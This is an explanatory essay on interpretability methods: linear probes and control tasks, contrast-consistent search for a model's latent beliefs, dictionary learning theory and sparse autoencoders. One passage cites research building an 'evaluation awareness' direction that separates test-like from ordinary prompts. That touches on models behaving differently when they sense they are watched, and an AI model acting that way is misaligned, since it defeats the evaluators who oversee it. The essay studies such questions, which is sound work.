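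They then rotated the 256 axes at random, which replaces every unit with a random direction but loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested.

The results are compatible because the tests differ. In BERT, a direction passed if readers could find any theme shared by its ten highest-scoring sentences. In AlexNet, it had to match a concept from a fixed list across the whole image collection. A random direction passes the first test easily and the second much less often. The AlexNet count after rotation was still a fifth of the original, so one match at this low threshold is not strong evidence about an individual direction.

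The rotation experiment also tests whether the neuron axes are special, which is a narrower question than whether a network has special directions. AlexNet's ReLUs privilege those axes. A transformer's residual stream has no privileged axes, so rotating it might make no difference even if it contained perfectly precise feature directions.

### Labels as a constraint

A fixed list of concepts helps because it rules out themes invented afterwards. Labels similarly limit which patterns an optimiser can find. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a labelled property from activations, and a linear probe does this with a single direction and a threshold. That direction has to separate the examples according to the labels people gave them.

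With few examples, this is hardly a constraint at all. Cover counted in 1965 how many ways of labelling N points in d dimensions a flat boundary through the origin can separate. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates the result. If every set of at most d points is linearly independent, the number is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For four points in a plane this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings. In three dimensions it gives 14 of 16, and in four dimensions all 16.

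In general, every labelling of N points in d dimensions is separable if N is at most d. At N = 2d exactly half are, and the fraction falls sharply around that point. In 768 dimensions, a random labelling of 1,400 points is separable with a probability of about 99.99 per cent, but for 1,700 points the probability is about 3 in 100,000. *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016) states that a random labelling of clearly fewer than 2d points is almost certainly separable. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that activations close to a surface of lower dimension allow fewer separations. For real data, the formula therefore gives an upper limit.

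Many published directions come from far fewer examples than this. Kim and colleagues define some of their concepts with about 30 images, and they point out that a random set of images also yields a concept vector. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images as the contrast, and keep a concept only if its measured effect on the network's output is consistent across runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and compares it with a random direction. This comparison shows what a projection scores without any fitting, but measuring what fitting alone can achieve requires fitting a direction to meaningless labels.

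Testing on fresh examples reveals when a probe has merely fitted its training set, but not when it has learned a simple rule unrelated to the property of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on new sentences in this task only by recognising words and remembering their tags.

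A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising words. The probes trained on almost 40,000 sentences, so more data wouldn't remove this problem.

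The control can also reverse a conclusion about the network. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher in the second. The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy only because word identity is easier to read there.

Selectivity depends on what the activations contain as well as on the probe. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the trained network with a random one, control accuracy fell substantially. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In the control task, each word always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table.

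A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses the risk that a probe infers only a hidden state's position and predicts the usual success rate there. One of its controls shuffles the success labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC (the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure) than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), real probes tracked whether a count was odd or even with at least 99.97 per cent accuracy, while probes with shuffled labels stayed at 50 per cent, the level expected by chance.

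Results like these rule out chance and the shortcuts that the controls cover, but showing that the network uses the property takes an intervention such as steering. Shi and colleagues therefore place a successful probe near the bottom of a scale of claims about features.

### Searching for truth without labels

Probes need labels, and nobody can supply them for some properties, such as whether a model internally treats a statement as true. What the model treats as true may differ from what it writes and from what its users believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing labels with the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They argued that few other features in a language model follow this rule. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in activation space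 that follows it.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair of two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run both texts through the model and record the activations, x⁺ for "Yes" and x⁻ for "No". These differ in an obvious way because the texts end in different words. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average x⁺ from each x⁺ and the average x⁻ from each x⁻.

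A linear probe then turns each activation into a number p between 0 and 1, the supposed probability that the text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to close to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. With p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

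Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each new one to mislead the model, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but that of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

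In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that the logical rule doesn't single out truth. Let h be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If a probe outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible. They also proved that, for any probe and any such property, swapping the probe's two outputs on certain questions produces a new probe that predicts the property, without changing a symmetrical version of the loss.

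The theorems show that such probes exist as functions, but as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a linear probe might be unable to express them, or training might never find them. Cover's count helps with the first doubt. To reproduce h, a linear probe has to put two activations per question on the correct sides of a boundary. It can do this for essentially any h if the activations are in general position and the number of questions is less than about half the number of dimensions. With more questions, it can reproduce only properties that the activations represent in some form, but a language model represents a great many of these.

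To see what training does in practice, the researchers planted competing properties in the prompts. In one experiment with the language model Chinchilla-70B, the questions asked whether a film review was positive. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, applied to the same contrast pairs, both picked up the random word. CCS gave different results depending on the probe's initial weights, which were the only difference between its 50 runs. In a substantial share of those runs, it separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100 per cent accuracy.

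Real datasets seldom contain such a blatant distraction, so another experiment added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive" to each prompt, with the opinion chosen at random. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the direction may depend only on whether the answer at the end of the text repeats the word Alice used, and may not represent her opinion.

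In a subtler version, the prompts asked for the topic of a text and described Alice as someone who always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS runs matched Alice's wrong answers for texts about companies, while accuracy on other topics stayed fairly high. The other unsupervised methods mostly identified the correct topic.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and principal component analysis agreed on more questions than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, even though principal component analysis does not use the logical rule. The results apparently depend mostly on the contrast pairs, which remove much of what the two texts have in common, so that both methods return the most prominent remaining difference. On ordinary prompts, that difference is often whether the answer is correct, which would explain the results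 of Burns and colleagues.

One response is to remove competing features before searching. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the activations into clusters before normalising them, so that the subtraction removes other prominent features along with the "Yes" and "No" endings. Burns has suggested that a model contains only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and then tell apart. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs of many groups and individuals, and each set of beliefs is roughly self-consistent.

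Another repair removes the dependence on initial weights. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) rewrites the search as an eigenproblem, a matrix calculation with a closed-form solution. The new method performs about as well as CCS and gives a reproducible answer, but that answer can still be wrong. When the prompts stated Alice's opinion outright, the CCS runs no longer varied with the seed, and the direction they agreed on predicted what Alice thought.

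## How sparsity turns a continuum into a finite list

Projection pursuit and contrast-consistent search score each direction separately. A researcher can't tell from these scores how many directions a network uses, or whether two high-scoring directions account for the same part of the data. Dictionary learning scores a list of directions together, by how accurately it can rebuild each activation from only a few directions on the list.

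### The dictionary learning problem

Start with N activations in d dimensions. The task is to choose K unit vectors v₁, …, v_K, the atoms, and K coefficients for each activation a, so that

a ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_Kv_K,

with at most k of the coefficients different from zero. The best dictionary has the smallest sum of squared distances between the activations and their reconstructions. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, state the problem this way for language-model activations, with K larger than d and N much larger than K. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, instead requires perfect reconstruction and minimises the number of non-zero coefficients.

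Projection pursuit scores each direction separately, so two nearly identical directions get nearly identical scores. In dictionary learning, the whole list of directions, or atoms, is chosen to explain all the data together. Adding a near-duplicate to the list hardly reduces the error, because an atom helps only if it explains something the other atoms leave unexplained.

The dictionary must have fewer atoms than there are activations. Tillmann points out that the problem is trivial if K can equal N, because the dictionary can then contain every activation and rebuild each one with a single coefficient. With fewer atoms, activations have to share them, and each atom is used to rebuild Nk/K activations on average. For a million activations, K = 16,384 and k = 64, that is about 3,900.

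This sharing also makes it harder to fit noise. A search for low kurtosis can get a perfect score in pure noise when there are about as many dimensions as samples. A dictionary has K(d − 1) adjustable numbers, and each activation adds d numbers to match but only k coefficients to fit them. For d = 768 and the values of K and k above, a perfect fit to noise should become impossible at roughly 18,000 activations. This count ignores the choice of atoms for each activation, so the true figure is higher, but a billion activations far exceed it. Rare atoms remain poorly constrained, as rare concepts are in projection pursuit.

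### Constraints that rule out rotation

Valentin and colleagues note that the problem has infinitely many solutions when the coefficients have no limit. Any d linearly independent vectors can rebuild every activation perfectly. If we rotate them all, we can choose new coefficients that keep the error at zero. A method therefore needs another constraint to single out one list, and the familiar methods differ in which constraint they impose.

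| Method | Constraint on the atoms | Constraint on the coefficients | Longest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Perpendicular | Uncorrelated | d |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Linearly independent | Statistically independent | d |
| k-means clustering | None | Exactly one non-zero, equal to 1 | N |
| Sparse dictionary | Length 1 | At most k non-zero | N |

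The last two rows are closely related. Stanford AI Lab describes K-SVD, a classical algorithm for learning dictionaries, as a generalisation of k-means that assigns each data point to several clusters at once.

A small example shows how much depends on the constraint. Take three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each data point is one of these vectors multiplied by 1 or 2, and all six possibilities are equally common. This is a small example of superposition, with three features in two dimensions and one feature active at a time.

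PCA finds the direction of greatest variance. The three vectors add up to zero, so the average data point is zero. The variance along a direction at angle θ is the average squared multiplier, 2.5, times the average of cos²θ, cos²(θ − 120°) and cos²(θ − 240°). That average is 1/2 for every θ, so the variance is 1.25 in every direction, and any pair of perpendicular axes is an equally valid PCA solution.

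Standard ICA looks for directions along which the projections are statistically independent, and therefore uncorrelated. When the variance is the same in every direction, projections are uncorrelated only if their directions are perpendicular, so ICA can return at most two directions here. No two of the three vectors are perpendicular, so at most one of the returned directions can be correct. If ICA scores directions by kurtosis, the score cannot distinguish even that one, because the excess kurtosis of these data is −0.96 in every direction. The average third power of the projection peaks at the three vectors, so a search for individual directions using that score could find them, but ICA still could not return all three.

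A sparse dictionary with K = 3 and k = 1 finds all three. The multiples of one atom form a line through the origin. The data lie on three such lines, so three atoms rebuild them perfectly only if one lies along each line. Rotating the correct atoms by 10 degrees leaves 3 per cent of the squared length of every point unexplained, and rotating them by 30 degrees leaves 25 per cent. At 60 degrees the error returns to zero because each atom again lies along one of the original lines, pointing the opposite way.

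Sparsity also limits the choice of dictionary in higher dimensions. A different dictionary that rebuilds the same data needs different coefficients, which must also be sparse. Rotating the coefficients usually makes them less sparse. For example, rotating (2, 0) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), which has two non-zero entries instead of one. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that if an invertible square matrix turns every list with at most k non-zero coefficients into another such list, and k is smaller than the length of the list, then the matrix can only reorder and rescale the coefficients. Fixing the atoms' length at 1 leaves only their order and signs undetermined.

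In the plane, this worked because k was 1. With k = 2, any two atoms that aren't parallel could rebuild every point, so the atoms could again be rotated freely. The researcher also had to supply the right K, which nobody knows for a language model.

### When the coefficients are unique

A dictionary is identifiable only if the data determine both the atoms and the coefficients. The coefficients are simpler, so we first assume for now that the dictionary is known.

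The exact condition uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. In the example, the spark is 3, because no two of the vectors are parallel but w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) shows that every set of coefficients with at most k nonzero entries is unique exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. If two such sets gave the same activation, their difference would combine at most 2k atoms into zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k. In the example, the condition holds for k = 1 but not for k = 2, where the point (1, 0) equals both w₁ and −w₂ − w₃.

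The spark can't exceed d + 1. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) states that a random dictionary reaches this maximum with probability 1, which makes coefficients unique for up to d/2 active atoms, or 384 when d = 768. This limit is generous, but checking the spark of a given dictionary means examining an enormous number of subsets of atoms. A set of atoms can also be independent but nearly dependent, in which case a tiny amount of noise could change which atoms appear active.

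Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, written μ. Bruckstein and colleagues show that coefficients are unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The bound comes from adding up interference. Suppose k atoms are active and the largest coefficient is 1. Projecting the activation onto the atom with that coefficient gives at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, since each of the other active atoms can subtract at most μ. Projecting it onto an inactive atom gives at most kμ. The active atom must have the larger projection if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the bound. Under the same condition, a simple method that picks one atom at a time always finds the right coefficients.

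If K is larger than d, the coherence can't be zero. It is at least √((K − d)/(d(K − 1))). For d = 768 and K = 16,384, this is

√(15,616/(768 × 16,383)) ≈ 0.0352.

The bound is then (1 + 28.4)/2 ≈ 14.7, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active atoms, even for the best possible dictionary of this size. Researchers often train dictionaries with many more active atoms, such as 64. A wider network helps little, because the limit grows only with the square root of d. Tripling d to 2,304 with the same K raises the limit to 26.

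Real dictionaries do worse than this. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest pair has an absolute cosine of about 0.21, which reduces the guarantee to two active atoms. A single pair with a cosine of 0.5 reduces it to one. Valentin and colleagues found that K-SVD produces highly coherent dictionaries by default, and they modified the algorithm to reduce the coherence. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks stored features in pairs of opposite directions, which the coherence bound treats as the worst case because it ignores that nonnegative coefficients would keep the two features apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an attempt to change the network instead, by fine-tuning a language model so that its activations are sparse combinations of a fixed dictionary with low coherence.

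A dictionary that fails the coherence test may still have unique coefficients, because the bound is based on the worst case, in which all the interference adds up. With 64 active atoms, coefficients of 1 and cosines of 0.035, the interference on one active atom could reach 63 × 0.035 ≈ 2.2, more than twice the signal. If the cosines have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is √63 × 0.035 ≈ 0.28. Even then, in a random dictionary, about nine of the 16,320 inactive atoms would have a projection larger than 1 in absolute value. A single round of projections would mistake some of them for active atoms, so coefficients can be unique and still be hard to compute.

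Restricted isometry, a subtler condition, requires the squared length of any combination of up to 2k atoms to lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the sum of the squared coefficients. When δ is small, every such group of atoms behaves almost as if its members were perpendicular. If δ is less than 1, two different sets of k coefficients can't produce the same activation, and the smaller δ is, the more noise it takes to make them indistinguishable. A pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.5 is compatible with δ = 0.5, although it makes the coherence bound too weak to be useful.

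Random dictionaries meet this condition with high probability if d is at least some constant times k log(K/k). For k = 64 and K = 16,384, k log(K/k) is about 355, so a width of 768 is enough if the constant is at most about 2.2. This is far more encouraging than a limit of 14, but a trained dictionary isn't random. Checking the condition exactly is intractable for large dictionaries, but researchers can estimate whether a trained sparse autoencoder meets it.

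### When the atoms are unique

In a real search, the atoms are unknown too, and the data must contain enough different combinations of them to tell them apart. Suppose every French text mentions Paris and no other text does. The two features are then always active together, so we can find the plane spanned by their directions from the activations, but perhaps not the directions themselves, because other pairs of atoms in the same plane would rebuild the data equally well.

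*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives a precise version of this requirement. The support of an activation is its set of active atoms. For each atom, the supports that contain it must have no other atom in common. For example, suppose 16,384 atoms are arranged in a 128-by-128 grid, and each row and each column is a support. Each atom is then the only one shared by its row and its column, so these 256 supports meet the requirement.

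Each support must also occur often enough, and here the theorems demand impossible amounts of data. Hillar and Sommer prove that a dictionary whose spark exceeds 2k is unique if the data include k + 1 random examples of every possible support. Take a dictionary 32 times as wide as the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with K = 73,728 and k = 80. The number of possible supports is

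73,728! / (80! × 73,648!) ≈ 3 × 10²⁷⁰.

No corpus could contain more than a negligible fraction of these supports. Garfinkle and Hillar showed that far fewer supports are enough, but their worst-case theorem requires so many examples of each that the total number of examples is still astronomical at this size.

These numbers are sufficient for uniqueness, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations of small problems, the chance that their proof applied approached 1 with a small fraction of the data the theorem requires. Valentin and colleagues cite a result by Jung and colleagues that, for Gaussian coefficients and noise, the number of samples needed grows at least with the square of the dictionary size K. Doubling K would therefore require at least four times as much data.

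Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also covers noise. If a second dictionary reconstructs the data to within a small error, its atoms differ from the true ones by at most a constant times that error, apart from order and scale. Under the theorem's conditions, any two runs that reconstruct the data well enough must therefore find nearly the same atoms, whatever algorithm or seed they use. If two runs disagree, at least one didn't reconstruct the data well enough, or the data don't meet the conditions.

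The second explanation is hard to rule out for language models. The theorems assume that a fixed list of directions generated the activations, with few directions active at a time and little of each activation left unexplained. Features that lie on a circle and activations with many weakly active features both violate this assumption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) therefore studies the best dictionaries for data that needn't have a sparse origin. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the solutions of dictionary learning algorithms are often identifiable in theory and in practice, but that sparse autoencoders have additional properties that hinder identifiability.

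### What the hardness proofs show

Even if there is a unique best dictionary, it may be impossible to find in a reasonable time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every instance of it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

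Dictionary learning is NP-hard even in cases that look simple. In *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015) prove this for two atoms with only one active at a time. They start from a problem known to be hard, dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that the links between them are as dense as possible. They turn each point into a data vector so that the best pair of atoms reveals the best division. A fast method for finding those atoms would therefore solve the graph problem too.

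Tillmann proves that minimising the number of non-zero coefficients is NP-hard even when K = d, so the difficulty doesn't come from having more atoms than dimensions. Under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no fast method can even guarantee a number of non-zero coefficients within a large factor of the minimum.

These worst-case proofs construct difficult data sets to rule out a method that is fast on every data set. Razaviyayn and colleagues build their data vectors from an arbitrary graph, and the vectors needn't lie near two lines. If they did lie exactly on two lines, the problem would be easy, because any two data points from different lines, scaled to length 1, would be the correct atoms. The problem might be similarly easy for activations that really are sparse combinations of fixed directions, but the hardness results don't settle whether it is.

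Guarantees for favourable data usually require a good starting point. Gribonval and Schnass, in *Dictionary Identification*, derive conditions under which the true dictionary is a local minimum of a common score, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Any small change to the dictionary then raises the score, so a method that keeps lowering it from a close enough start will end at the true dictionary. Other researchers have proved that methods which alternate between updating the coefficients and updating the atoms converge to the right answer, but Valentin and colleagues caution that the assumptions typically don't hold in practice. Razaviyayn and colleagues prove only that their own algorithms approach points where the score has no downhill slope, and a better dictionary may exist elsewhere.

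Random starting values are far from the true dictionary. Of 16,384 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the one nearest to a given feature direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.14 with it. The score also has many separate minima, because reordering the atoms or flipping their signs gives an equally good dictionary. Every solution with K atoms therefore has 2^K × K! equivalent copies, and a dictionary halfway between two copies is usually poor. The random start determines which copy a run approaches, which is harmless if all the minima are copies of one dictionary. However, the guarantees don't exclude minima with different atoms.

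### From image patches to language models

Dictionary learning began as a model of vision. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a sparse dictionary for small patches of natural photographs. As Garfinkle and Hillar recount, the atoms resembled the patterns that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. Other algorithms and photograph collections gave similar atoms, which suggested that these patterns might be a property of natural images. The uniqueness theorems were developed partly to explain this agreement.

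Hillar and Sommer describe a related finding that anticipates superposition. Researchers used a random matrix to compress 16-by-16-pixel image patches to half as many numbers, then learned a sparse dictionary from the compressed data. The dictionary's atoms looked like noise, but the familiar edge-like patterns reappeared when the sparse coefficients were correlated with the original patches. The compression had preserved the sparse coefficients.

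Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model in 2021. The following year, Elhage and colleagues listed this method as one of three ways to deal with superposition. Another was to train networks without superposition. Anthropic tried this and gave it up, because neurons could remain polysemantic even when only one was active at a time. For example, a network might have a single neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next word. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

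In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) built on an earlier report by Sharkey and colleagues. They compared the directions in a sparse dictionary with the neuron axes, random directions, and directions found by PCA and ICA. They worked mainly with the residual streams of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In the main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many atoms as the stream had dimensions.

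Language models wrote and tested a description of each direction, and each method's score was the average correlation between predicted and actual activations over 150 directions. In the early layers, the sparse dictionary scored far higher than all the alternatives, but its advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 it scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer it scored barely higher than the alternatives.

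Individual atoms' scores varied widely around the average. The first five atoms in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The comparison was also uneven. ICA ran on less data because it converged slowly, and the dictionary's atoms had a learned threshold below which they counted as inactive. In the team's preliminary tests on a different layer, giving random directions a similar threshold did not noticeably change their scores.

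A second experiment tested whether the atoms affect the model's output. The researchers used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They replaced "Bob" with another name, ran the model, recorded the coefficients, and copied some of them into the run on the original sentence. Copying coefficients for a few atoms from the sparse dictionary moved the model's predictions closer to those for the altered sentence than copying coefficients for the same number of principal components.

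A dictionary trained in the same way but without the penalty that makes coefficients sparse had no such advantage. This control is the study's best evidence that sparsity itself matters, since neither a longer list nor the training procedure alone produced the effect. But dictionaries trained with a stronger penalty rebuilt activations less accurately, so even copying all their atoms left the predictions further from the target.

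Sparse autoencoders didn't score best in every early comparison. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, examined a layer of 256 neurons in an image classifier and scored each direction by how similar its five most activating images were to one another. Directions from k-means averaged −0.0159, where higher is better, and those from the best sparse autoencoder averaged −0.0188. The k-means directions also scored higher than PCA, ICA and individual neurons. But k-means directions outscored neurons even in untrained networks, so outscoring neurons doesn't by itself show that a direction reflects something the network has learned.

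Anthropic chose sparse autoencoders over classical dictionary learning for two reasons. The first was scale, since its researchers wanted to train dictionaries of up to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. The second was that a classical algorithm, which solves a hard optimisation problem for each activation, might recover features that the network's own much simpler computations cannot extract.

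Valentin and colleagues later overcame much of the first difficulty by redesigning K-SVD to process many activations and atoms in parallel. Stanford AI Lab estimated that this cut the time for one dictionary from more than 30 days to 8 minutes. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the resulting dictionaries performed about as well as sparse autoencoders on six measures, including reconstruction, concept detection and how well short descriptions fit the atoms. The researchers take this as a sign that sparse autoencoders find strong solutions, since two very different optimisers reached similar results. But both methods might fall short of the best dictionary by a similar amount, and they may have found different atoms despite their similar scores.

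## How the coefficients are computed

The coefficients specify which of a dictionary's atoms are active in a given activation, and during training they also determine how each atom changes. Two methods that start from the same dictionary and data can therefore end with different atoms if they compute the coefficients differently.

### How a coefficient moves its atom

Suppose a method has chosen coefficients for an activation a and rebuilt it as â = c₁v₁ + … + c_Kv_K. The error is the squared length of the residual, a − â. Its gradient with respect to the atom vᵢ is

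−2cᵢ(a − â).

Gradient descent moves each atom along the residual by an amount proportional to its coefficient cᵢ, so an atom with a coefficient of zero doesn't move. The method then rescales each atom to length 1, so only the part of the residual perpendicular to that atom has a lasting effect.

Training averages this gradient over many activations, which slows the learning of rarely active atoms. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) calculate the slowdown for 16,384 atoms, where the second most common is active half as often as the first, the third one-third as often, and so on. Plain gradient descent then takes at least 16,384 times as long to correct the slowest-learning errors as the fastest. With Adam, the optimiser used to train many sparse autoencoders, the ratio is still at least 128 in a simplified analysis.

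### Solving for the coefficients

The classical approach, sparse coding, solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation. With the dictionary fixed, it looks for the coefficients that minimise

½‖a − â‖² + λ(|c₁| + … + |c_K|).

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, describe the standard algorithm, ISTA, and a faster version called FISTA. ISTA works as follows:

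1. Set every coefficient to zero.
2. Project the residual on each atom and add a fraction η of the result to that atom's coefficient.
3. Move every coefficient towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the coefficients stop changing.

If two atoms have a cosine of 0.6 and the activation equals the first atom, the correct coefficients are 1 and 0, but projecting the activation onto the atoms gives 1 and 0.6. The table shows what ISTA does with η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

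| Round | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0 |

In the first round, both atoms get nonzero coefficients for the same part of the activation. As the first coefficient grows, it accounts for more of the activation, so the second coefficient shrinks. The threshold then sets the second coefficient to zero.

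The wrong coefficients would also damage the dictionary. With 1 and 0.6, the rebuilt activation is v₁ + 0.6v₂ and the residual is −0.6v₂. At a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step turns the first atom about 6 degrees away from the second, although the first was already right. With ISTA's coefficients, the residual is 0.1v₁, which lies along the first atom and so doesn't turn it.

ISTA returns 0.9 instead of 1 because the penalty shrinks the coefficients, an effect called shrinkage. For a single atom with a true coefficient of 3 and λ = 0.5, ISTA minimises ½(3 − c)² + 0.5c, which gives c = 2.5. Raising c from 2.5 to 3 would reduce the error term by 0.125 but increase the penalty by 0.25. With one atom, every active coefficient shrinks by 0.5, so a true coefficient of 1 becomes 0.5 and anything below 0.5 becomes 0. Some papers omit the factor ½, in which case the same λ gives c = 2.75.

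### Predicting the coefficients instead

Repeating this loop for billions of activations is expensive. A sparse autoencoder replaces it with an encoder that predicts all the coefficients in one pass, an approach known as amortised inference. The encoder has a reading vector rᵢ and a bias βᵢ for each atom, and it computes

cᵢ = σ(rᵢ · (a − b) + βᵢ),

where σ is a function that sets most of the values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as b + c₁v₁ + … + c_Kv_K, with the same offset b. Training adjusts the reading vectors, atoms and biases together to reduce the reconstruction error, plus a sparsity penalty in some versions.

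The reading vector can differ from the atom, just as a feature's reading direction can differ from its writing direction. In the two-atom example, the vector (v₂ − 0.6v₁)/0.64 gives 0 on the first atom and 1 on the second, so a single projection onto it gives the second atom's coefficient, which took ISTA ten rounds. Anthropic observed something similar in its trained autoencoders, where several atoms for base64 text (data written as letters and digits) pointed in similar directions but their reading vectors were further apart. A replication published with the paper found a median cosine of only 0.5 between an atom and its reading vector.

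The main versions of the sparse autoencoder differ in σ. Suppose the linear part of the encoder gives the values (2.0, 1.2, 0.8, −0.4) for activation A and (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, −0.1) for activation B.

| Version | Rule | Kept for A | Kept for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Keep positive values | 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 |
| TopK, k = 2 | Keep the k largest per activation | 2.0, 1.2 | 0.9, 0.5 |
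| BatchTopK, k = 2 | Keep the largest in the batch, k per activation on average | 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.9 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 0.7 | Keep values above each atom's learned threshold | 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.9 |

With ReLU, the penalty makes the coefficients sparse during training but also shrinks them. An autoencoder could lower the penalty by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller, so the atoms must have length 1. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) instead used TopK, which needs no penalty and lets the researcher set the number of active atoms directly. TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU at the same sparsity, and its advantage grew with dictionary size.

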